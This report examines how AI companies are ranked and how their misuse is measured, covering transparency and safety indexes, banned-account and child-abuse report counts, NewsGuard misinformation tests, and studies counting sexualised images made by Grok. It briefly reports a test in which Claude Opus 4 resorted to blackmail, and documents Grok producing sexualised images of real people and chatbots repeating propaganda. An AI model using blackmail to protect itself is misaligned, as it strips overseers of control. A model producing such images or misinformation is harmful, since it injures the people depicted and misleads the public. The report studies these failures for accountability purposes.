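Companies earn points for disclosure, whatever it reveals. A company can even earn the point for explaining which safeguard addresses which risk by reporting that it does nothing to reduce risks. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for publishing risk evaluations, one of which showed Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in 84 percent of test runs. Anthropic did not earn the point for outside testing before release, because it named several testers but not the terms on which they worked.

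The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, existing safety tests and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, and each chose how to weight the indicators. A few indicators measure safety practice only indirectly, such as whether a company returned the institute's survey.

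SaferAI, another nonprofit, assesses only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on frameworks, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

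### The latest scores

The table gives the latest results of the two repeated rankings. A dash means the ranking did not cover the company in that edition.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Change from 2024 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | – | – |
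| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | C | C |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | – | D | F |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | – | F |
| Midjourney | 14 | – | – | – |
| xAI | 14 | – | D | F |
| Z.ai | – | – | D | D− |

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Any of the twelve could reach 51 percent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

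Small differences in these rankings mean little. OpenAI dropped to a C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place. The rankings also disagree with each other. DeepSeek scored a point more than Meta for transparency, but the safety experts failed DeepSeek and gave Meta a D+.

### What companies did after the transparency scores

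The average transparency score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025.

The rise is the best evidence here that a scorecard changed what AI developers did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the edition six months earlier. Wan and colleagues report that every company in both editions released previously unpublished information, on about 17 indicators on average. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, and several clarified how they enforced their usage policies. Companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

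However, in 2023 the researchers looked for what companies had already published, while in 2024 they asked companies to write reports. A company could then gain points just by answering a question, for example by stating that it used no human workers to create training data. The study had no comparison group of companies that were asked for reports but did not have their scores published, so the request alone may have caused much of the rise. The American spam experiment did include a group that received only private reports, and those reports had no detectable effect.

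Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of roughly 55 points to 49, while the four scored for the first time averaged under 22. The criteria also became stricter. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Under the old rules, a description of a model's abilities as vague as "text generation" could help earn a point. Under the new ones, a company has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

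Some of the decline was real, though, because companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data or the energy used in training, and OpenAI no longer named its computing provider. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers scored a publicly downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

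IBM and Writer improved despite the stricter criteria. IBM's gain of 31 points came partly from learning what the scorers wanted. The researchers had supplied example answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers copied their format. But the answers also contained information that most competitors kept secret, such as an estimated cost of 10 million dollars for building its model. (Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers state that these did not affect the scores, and they publish their reasoning for each point.)

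After seeing their draft scores in 2025, companies also corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. With some of these changes, companies probably just pointed out information the researchers had missed.

The case closest to an actual safeguard is protection against the theft of AI models. Earlier researchers had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the US government to protect their models had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the new disclosures. The disclosures don't show whether any company spent more on security.

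### What happened to the safety grades

The Future of Life Institute has become more open about using its AI Safety Index to put pressure on companies. When the first edition came out in 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In a short summary of the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says the goal is to create reputational pressure by making companies' practices visible and comparable.

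In that first edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got a D+ or lower. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since moved up to a C. However, of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta got a higher grade in the second, while four got lower grades and three stayed the same.

Meta's grade rose from an F to a D+. Embarrassment over the F may have prompted the improvement, but a leadership change or upcoming legal deadlines could have produced it without a grade. The experts credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing, and they noticed a change in its attitude to risk after its leadership was reshuffled. Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as the deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

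The lower grades also have several possible explanations. The 2026 edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI's conduct may also have played a part, as the experts criticised the company over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey.

More worryingly, the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios reported this under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the index attracted the kind of publicity it was meant to. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions of a framework without a clear justification.

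Some of the weakened promises now depend on what competitors do. Companies were using their competitors as a reason to promise less, although comparison is supposed to make them catch up with the best. Tang and colleagues found a weak form of the same problem among spamming networks. Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation when he spoke to Fortune (2025) about the previous edition.

### Companies' objections

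Several companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, refused to take part in the 2025 transparency index. One company told Wan and colleagues that it was not an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

The more serious objection is that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models.

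Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs, but they point to how differently companies in the same market behave. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into its model. Anthropic and Google, which both cite security elsewhere, disclosed enough about their protections against model theft to earn that point. The theft example is a good one, but IBM's is weaker because its model cost $10 million and so probably contains fewer secrets that a leading developer would want to copy.

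The researchers also made concessions. They now ask for a company's five largest sources of data instead of all of them. If a company lacks a figure because a supplier holds it, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

Companies in different countries are harder to compare fairly. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because they work under more binding rules, so the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

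### How the scorecards treat misuse

The transparency index comes closest to scoring companies on whether they publish misuse figures. Since 2025, a company has earned a point for publishing statistics on how often it enforces its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. It can earn another point for disclosing misuse incidents. The researchers modeled their indicators for acceptable use policies partly on social media platforms' enforcement reports. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers how much misuse a company detects or how fast it responds.

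The enforcement point is one of five for acceptable use policies. All 13 companies earned the two points for stating who may use their models and for what. The other three points cover publishing enforcement statistics, explaining how the company enforces its rules, and stating whether the rules differ between regions. Only Anthropic earned all three, which means it published enforcement statistics. Meta earned none of the three, and the other eleven companies earned one or two.

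The index almost certainly did not cause Anthropic to publish these statistics. Anthropic (2025) had published its number of banned accounts by 27 February 2025, two months before the researchers contacted companies about that year's edition. It has kept updating the figure and reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The score does not depend on how many accounts a company bans, so a company that had banned ten could earn the same point.

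For its winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected what eight developers had published about serious incidents, including misuse. The table summarises the findings.

| Company | Published information on misuse |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two misuse reports in 2025, plus totals of banned accounts and appeals |
| OpenAI | Eight reports since February 2024 on operations it had disrupted, with some counts of banned accounts |
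| Google DeepMind | One report, in January 2025 |
| Meta | Regular reports on its social platforms, none on its frontier AI models |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | No misuse reports listed |

Only one of the eight developers was listed as publishing totals for banned accounts across its services. The institute noted that Chinese law requires providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, but those reports don't let the public compare companies. Z.ai said it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. This was the closest any developer came to giving a response time, but it applies to faulty models rather than to customers misusing working ones.

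The two indexes can also give different impressions of the same company. In 2024, the transparency researchers quoted a detailed account from OpenAI of how its staff and automated systems detected violations and warned, suspended or banned users. The document for its 2025 flagship model included much less about this, and Wan and colleagues list this reduction among the company's steps backwards. But OpenAI continued to report publicly on misuse in 2025, publishing three reports that year on misuse it had disrupted.

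SaferAI's criteria include safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring of how people use a model. But the researchers read companies' commitments, and a framework can describe an excellent monitoring system without stating how much misuse it catches.

### From ranking policies to ranking misuse

The transparency index shows that AI developers notice when somebody scores them by name, and that some will do extra work to score better. Most of that work was writing disclosures, such as stating what hardware trained a model, which costs little compared with hiring investigators or turning away paying customers. A misuse ranking would have to motivate these more expensive measures, just as the hard part for ISPs was paying for clean-up.

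Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reason to aim for the top. If so, a misuse ranking would mainly affect companies near the bottom, as in the American spam experiment, where only the largest spammers improved. xAI doesn't fit this pattern. It tied for last in the index in December 2025 and stopped answering the safety survey the following spring.

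None of the three scorecards compares its scores with how often people misuse each company's models, so readers can't tell whether companies with better policy scores have less misuse.

Getting developers to cooperate may be the biggest obstacle. Researchers could count spam from networks that had never agreed to take part, but many of the figures needed to compare misuse are in the developers' own records. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Disclosures could only raise a company's score on that index, so companies would have much more reason to refuse a comparison in which their own figures could put them last.

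## Misuse counts that AI companies report themselves

Some of the figures a misuse ranking would need are already public. AI developers publish reports on misuse they have stopped, Anthropic counts the accounts it bans, and a US child-protection organisation publishes how many abuse reports each company has sent it. None of these is a misuse rate, because each depends heavily on how hard a company looks for misuse and what it decides to report.

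### What the threat reports cover

In a threat report, a developer describes people it caught misusing its models and what they were trying to do. The September edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven subjects: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another AI model on Claude's answers.

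OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, contains seven case studies: four on covert influence operations, two on scams and one on the targeting of people in the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers one campaign, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers two. These later reports contain fewer cases because of their format, so the lower count doesn't mean that misuse of ChatGPT fell.

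Google's reports come from a team that studies attackers in general, so their cases can't be used as a count of misuse of Gemini, Google's AI model. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini misuse, but also on the team's own research and on investigations by Mandiant, the Google unit that helps companies after a break-in. A later edition also covers misuse of other companies' tools. Microsoft's threat researchers publish on attackers too, but the July 2026 report that Anthropic cites describes a method of attack, not misuse of a Microsoft model.

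In the table, a dash means that the Future of Life Institute listed no company-wide total in its winter 2025 review.

| Company | Threat reports in 2026 | What they cover | Total accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September | Selected cases in seven areas | 11.4 million, January–June 2026 |
| OpenAI | February, August, October | Seven, one and two case studies | – |
| Google | February, May and a later edition | Gemini misuse mixed with other investigations | – |
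| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | None listed in winter 2025 for their AI models | – | – |

Counting cases would not fill the gaps, because a case can be almost any size and still count as one. One of OpenAI's February cases involved a single ChatGPT account, whose user had links to Chinese law enforcement. The user's notes described an effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, to silence critics. In another case, OpenAI banned "a small set" of accounts whose users had asked for information about Americans and drafted suspicious emails.

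### Which cases companies choose to tell

Anthropic writes that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. That is a sensible choice for warning other defenders, who learn more from a new kind of attack than from another ordinary scam. But the cases are close to useless for comparing companies, because readers don't know how many Anthropic left out.

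The warnings seem valuable. Anthropic passes information to the authorities and to other companies where appropriate, and hopes that other developers will recognise the same patterns on their own services. Anthropic had also seen the method described in Microsoft's July report, in an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets. An AI developer may see attackers preparing the kind of attack that a security company usually sees only when it reaches the victim.

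Developers also need one another's reports because attackers move between models. The user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The same network ran AI models on its own computers, where no developer could monitor their use. A refusal can therefore keep a developer's count low without preventing the harm.

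Anthropic has also published a more systematic analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted what their users did according to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, and it shared some of the results through Verizon's annual report on data breaches. If other developers used the same catalogue, readers could at least compare the kinds of attack each company sees. But Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a full analysis, so the number is a poor measure of how common such attacks are.

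Threat reports are also good publicity. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), an article on the security news site The Record, described the two campaigns from OpenAI's October report in some detail. Its headline credits OpenAI with stopping the misuse, although the same facts could have produced a headline about Russian operatives using ChatGPT. Anthropic points out that only one of its cases, about distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to help with cyberattacks. The safeguards may well explain why there was only one such case, but Anthropic selected the cases, and its investigators may also have missed misuse of those models.

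A company's commercial interests can also affect what it counts as misuse. Distillation, for example, can help a competitor copy an expensive model. The developer is the most obvious victim, though distillation may also harm the public if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. A table meant to show harm to outsiders would have to list distillation separately from fraud and hacking.

The number of cases a company reports also depends on how many investigators it employs. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it finds cases through automated detection, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. A developer that does none of this has nothing to publish. ChatGPT and Claude may appear in more threat reports than Grok or DeepSeek mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse and write about it, rather than because criminals prefer their products.

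### Millions of banned accounts

A total of banned accounts avoids some of this selection, because the company can't leave out the dull cases. Anthropic's totals show a different problem. The company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

Misuse probably did not grow eightfold in six months. Anthropic may have gained users or become better at detecting misuse, and it seems to have widened what it counts. In early 2025 it said the bans were for breaches of its usage policy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) adds breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. A ban for signing up from an unsupported country to get help with homework could now count the same as a ban for fraud. Anthropic doesn't break down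 the bans by reason, and the page doesn't give the number of active accounts, which readers would need to calculate a rate.

More bans also mean more mistakes. Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans in the first half of 2025 and 42,000 a year later, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from roughly 3 to 11 percent. A ranking that rewarded companies for banning many accounts would encourage them to ban people on weak evidence, while one that penalized high ban counts would encourage them to stop looking for misuse.

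EU law may make these totals easier to compare. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their content moderation, and OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies figures for all of that year on a standard template. Anthropic has published a report under the same law, but it starts in May 2025 and covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so the two companies' figures still aren't directly comparable.

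### Child-abuse reports by company

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a US nonprofit that receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline and makes them available to the police. US companies must report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM), child sex trafficking or online enticement of children that they become aware of. Every year NCMEC publishes the number of reports from each company by name. These counts are the closest thing to a public league table that includes AI developers, although NCMEC doesn't adjust them for company size.

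According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports, but just over 300 did, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total.

A low number can mean that a service has little abuse, that it is small, or that nobody is checking. Companies are legally required to report only the abuse they become aware of, and they can choose whether to use NCMEC's list of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Meta, which sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, told the Senate that its high figures reflect its investment in detection and are "not an indication that the problem is worse". Meta benefits from this reading, but it is reasonable, and some politicians share it. In April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google, Microsoft, Discord and X why their reports had fallen,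 according to her office's *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online* (2025).

Changes in the law can also affect the counts. Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory, and regards the new figure as more realistic (*The Work Never Stops*, 2026).

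The table gives recent figures for AI companies. They come from the companies' own publications and letters, except for Invoke AI's, which NCMEC gave to the Senate.

| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | 1,098,047, of which Amazon later retracted all but 4,376 |
| xAI | 2025 | Over 135,000 |
| xAI | 1 January–22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 |
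| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 |
| Invoke AI | 2025 | 2,838 |

Google and Meta are missing because their totals cover much more than AI. WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) says that Google's figures do not separate AI from the rest. It also says that OpenAI sent about 80 times as many child exploitation reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, but cautions that such a rise may reflect changes in a company's moderation.

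OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but it has a much larger audience and its products generate images. The companies also count differently. Anthropic's 2025 figures count pieces of content (613 in the first half of the year and 5,005 in the second), so they aren't comparable with its 2026 figures, which count reports. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one file. xAI sent NCMEC fuller reports on 28,255 users in January 2026. If those users account for all its 2025 reports, xAI sent nearly five reports per user.

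Most of Anthropic's reports concern files that users uploaded, not anything its model produced. Anthropic checks uploads against hashes of known CSAM, and matches accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports. A developer could therefore report a high count even if its chatbot refused every abusive request, as long as users can upload images and the developer checks them.

### A million reports from one scan

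Reports to NCMEC with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been checking its training data, so most of that year's increase does not reflect criminals spreading AI-made abuse images.

Amazon trains its AI models partly on images and videos from the public web. It scanned billions of items for known CSAM, removed everything the software flagged, and reported each item to NCMEC automatically through a separate account called Amazon AI Services. The reports didn't identify a suspect or a location, so the police could not act on any of them. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the account in 2024.

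Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's reporting form for different reasons. Amazon ticked it for pictures that an AI model might have been trained on, but many readers took the total number of ticked reports as a count of pictures that AI had made. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* estimates that nearly 80 percent of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg asked about Amazon's numbers.

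Amazon compared badly in Bloomberg's story. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports in 2024, and the head of the CyberTipline called the new figure "really an outlier" that raised questions about Amazon's safeguards (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon's staff later reviewed the flagged items and concluded that 99.6 percent were false alarms. In a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) said it had confirmed 4,376 items as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. This cut the year's total for all of Amazon from about 1.12 million reports to 26,500. Techdirt's correction to the headlines was also wrong, because it had described the reports as matches to known abuse images.

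Amazon should have checked the results before reporting them, or at least checked them sooner. But scanning the data and removing anything suspicious was a precaution. A ranking by number of reports would have ranked Amazon far worse than a developer that trained on the same websites without scanning anything, because that developer would have had nothing to report.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC's categories add up to about 330,000 AI-related reports for 2025. In roughly 182,000 of them, users possessed AI-generated CSAM, tried to make it, or used AI tools on existing abuse images. Another 12,000 concerned CSAM that companies found in training data. In the other 133,000 reports, or about 40 percent, the company gave too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved.

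Even the definition of an AI-related report is unsettled. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff asked NCMEC in a letter what makes a report AI-related. He also asked which companies had still not registered to send reports after NCMEC contacted them, and which of those companies had AI products that appeared in other companies' reports (Ossoff, 2026). The answers would help fill the largest gap in the table, which leaves out companies that never report anything.

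### Naming companies whose reports are no use

NCMEC objects to companies using raw totals as proof of diligence. It told the Senate that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. It therefore also publishes a list of companies that sent at least 100 reports in a year, more than half of which lacked the information needed to locate the offence. Four of the twelve companies on the 2025 list sell or develop AI: Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots.

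This percentage is a fairer measure than the total because a company can't score worse just by finding more abuse, and the company controls what it writes in a report. But a service full of abuse could still get a perfect score, because the percentage measures how well companies help the police.

In April 2026, Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon and xAI. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) listed each company's faults, such as that more than 90 percent of xAI's reports had originally lacked enough information about the user. Four months later, NCMEC wrote to Grassley that all eight had significantly improved their reports after his "direct outreach". The committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) describes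 the changes. Amazon began having people confirm suspected CSAM from the web before reporting it, and xAI added users' details and, where relevant, the prompts they had typed.

Some of the improvement came before the inquiry, so the inquiry can't explain all of it. In xAI's reply to Grassley, Fernández (2026) wrote that NCMEC had raised the problem in late 2025 and that the company had sent fuller reports by 10 January, three months before the senator's letter. According to the committee, NCMEC met xAI staff at the company's headquarters, but this did not resolve the problem, and NCMEC had to go to X Corp. before xAI fixed the reports. In both accounts, xAI responded to private pressure from an organisation that could compare its reports with those of other companies, somewhat as the Dutch ISPs did after their closed meeting.

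In its annual report, NCMEC singles out three of the twelve poor reporters for improvements in early 2026: Amazon AI Services, xAI and the dating app Grindr. Only these three were also in Grassley's inquiry. Each had sent more than 100,000 reports, while the other listed companies whose totals the committee published had each sent fewer than 3,000. NCMEC and the Senate both had good reason to concentrate on the largest sources of useless reports. The other nine companies had had little time to react to the list, so we can't conclude that they ignored it. But direct contact seems to have done more than the list itself, as it may have with the Dutch companies that hosted CSAM.

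The improvements required more than a better-written policy, since Amazon reviewed more than a million reports and xAI rebuilt the software that produces its reports. But both companies had a legal duty to report and faced a Senate committee. A developer with a poor record on spam or scams would be under much less pressure.

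## Outside tests that name chatbots, and the Grok image case

A company's own count of misuse depends on how hard the company looks for it. Outsiders can avoid this problem by putting the same questions to every chatbot and scoring the answers, or by counting what a chatbot produces if its output appears in public. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, has been testing chatbots since 2024. In early 2026, several groups counted public output after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people on the social network X.

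### How NewsGuard scores chatbots

In each round, NewsGuard picks ten false claims that are spreading in the news. Testers ask about each claim in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request like one a propagandist might make (Euronews, 2025). In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with a mild warning still counts as misinformation.

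Only the malicious requests are misuse. When a chatbot gets a neutral question wrong, it misleads a user who meant no harm. A total score combines both kinds of failure, so a chatbot that often gets neutral questions wrong could rank below one that writes propaganda on request.

Thirty prompts is also a small sample. If a chatbot repeats false claims in 10 of 30 answers, its score is 33 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 51 percent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a chatbot that repeats a claim in response to one prompt is likely to repeat it when the prompt is reworded. Two chatbots would need very different scores before anyone could be confident that one was worse.

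For the first year, NewsGuard published its results without saying which chatbot got which score. It first named them on 4 September 2025. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time on average, up from 18 percent a year earlier. According to TechBriefly (2025), Pi, made by Inflection AI, had the highest rate.

The average therefore almost doubled while the scores were anonymous. This is consistent with anonymous scores putting no pressure on developers, but the chatbots had also changed. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had made their chatbots refuse fewer questions and given them web access. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to repeat more falsehoods.

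A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 of the 30 prompts, debunks 15 and repeats 5 false claims. Its developer then stops it from refusing, and it debunks half of those 10 claims and repeats the rest. It now debunks 20 claims and repeats 10, so its misinformation rate has doubled from 17 to 33 percent. But if NewsGuard counted refusals as failures too, the failure rate would have dropped from 50 to 33 percent.

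### Did the named chatbots improve?

After a year of testing, NewsGuard found that the models still failed in the same areas, although developers had advertised better accuracy. Google, for example, had said its Gemini 2.5 models were more accurate because they reasoned before answering.

NewsGuard has since switched from monthly to quarterly tests. The January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average for 11 chatbots at just over 28 percent, down from 35 percent in the first edition to name the chatbots. Naming them may have contributed to the drop, but the testers also used a different set of ten claims and one more chatbot, and some developers had released new models in the meantime. All the chatbots face the same ten claims, so an easy set can lower every score.

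A better test would be whether Pi and the other low scorers moved closer to the average, just as van Eeten compared the worst Dutch ISPs with their market. Pi was still tested in 2026, but NewsGuard's public page for January gives only the overall rate, and its page for the May edition, published on 8 June, gives no rate. Readers have to fill in a form to get either report, which few ordinary users will do to choose a chatbot, although a developer's staff easily could.

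Using new claims each time prevents a developer from raising its score by blocking the prompts from the last round, but it also makes the rounds hard to compare. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard warns that repeating a test weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots can by then find articles debunking the claim.

This may explain a better result from August 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some products' summaries above search results were less reliable. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had up to eight months to debunk them. The chatbots may also have improved since January,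 or the questions may have been easier.

### Counting Grok's images

Grok has an account on X. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the result publicly. Outsiders could therefore count the results, much as earlier researchers had counted spam.

Journalists at the New York Times made one of the two best-known estimates. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8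 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. From this, CCDH estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in total, including 23,338 of children.

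Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the first figure is only about 30,000 images in either direction. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for images that the software or its users misclassified.

The counts depend more on each group's definitions than on chance. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither group limited its count to real people who had not consented. In a commentary on the case, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and its category of sexualised images of children may not match the legal definition of CSAM.

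A later study came closer to measuring abuse itself. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They work at Delft University of Technology, where another group had earlier compared the Dutch ISPs. Grok made an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available for 50,041 of those.

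The researchers counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05 percent of all conversations in the sample. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and so may have consented. Excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

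| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 19 February–27 March |
| Sample | 525,000 images | 20,000 images | 50,041 conversations |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled |
| Share of sample | At least 41% | 65% | 2.94–3.05% |
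| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | – |

The table's figures of 65 and 3 percent use such different definitions that nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a real improvement, and Fontana and colleagues have no data from before X restricted Grok. The range from 2.94 to 3.05 percent reflects only how one treats the 57 doubtful cases, so it is not a margin of error. Human judgement adds more uncertainty. When three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations independently, they mostly agreed, but they sometimes differed on whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. Only one person checked the flagged conversations, to spare colleagues the disturbing material.

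The 1,526 cases in the study's sample came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine could have prevented about 300 cases, provided they didn't return under new names.

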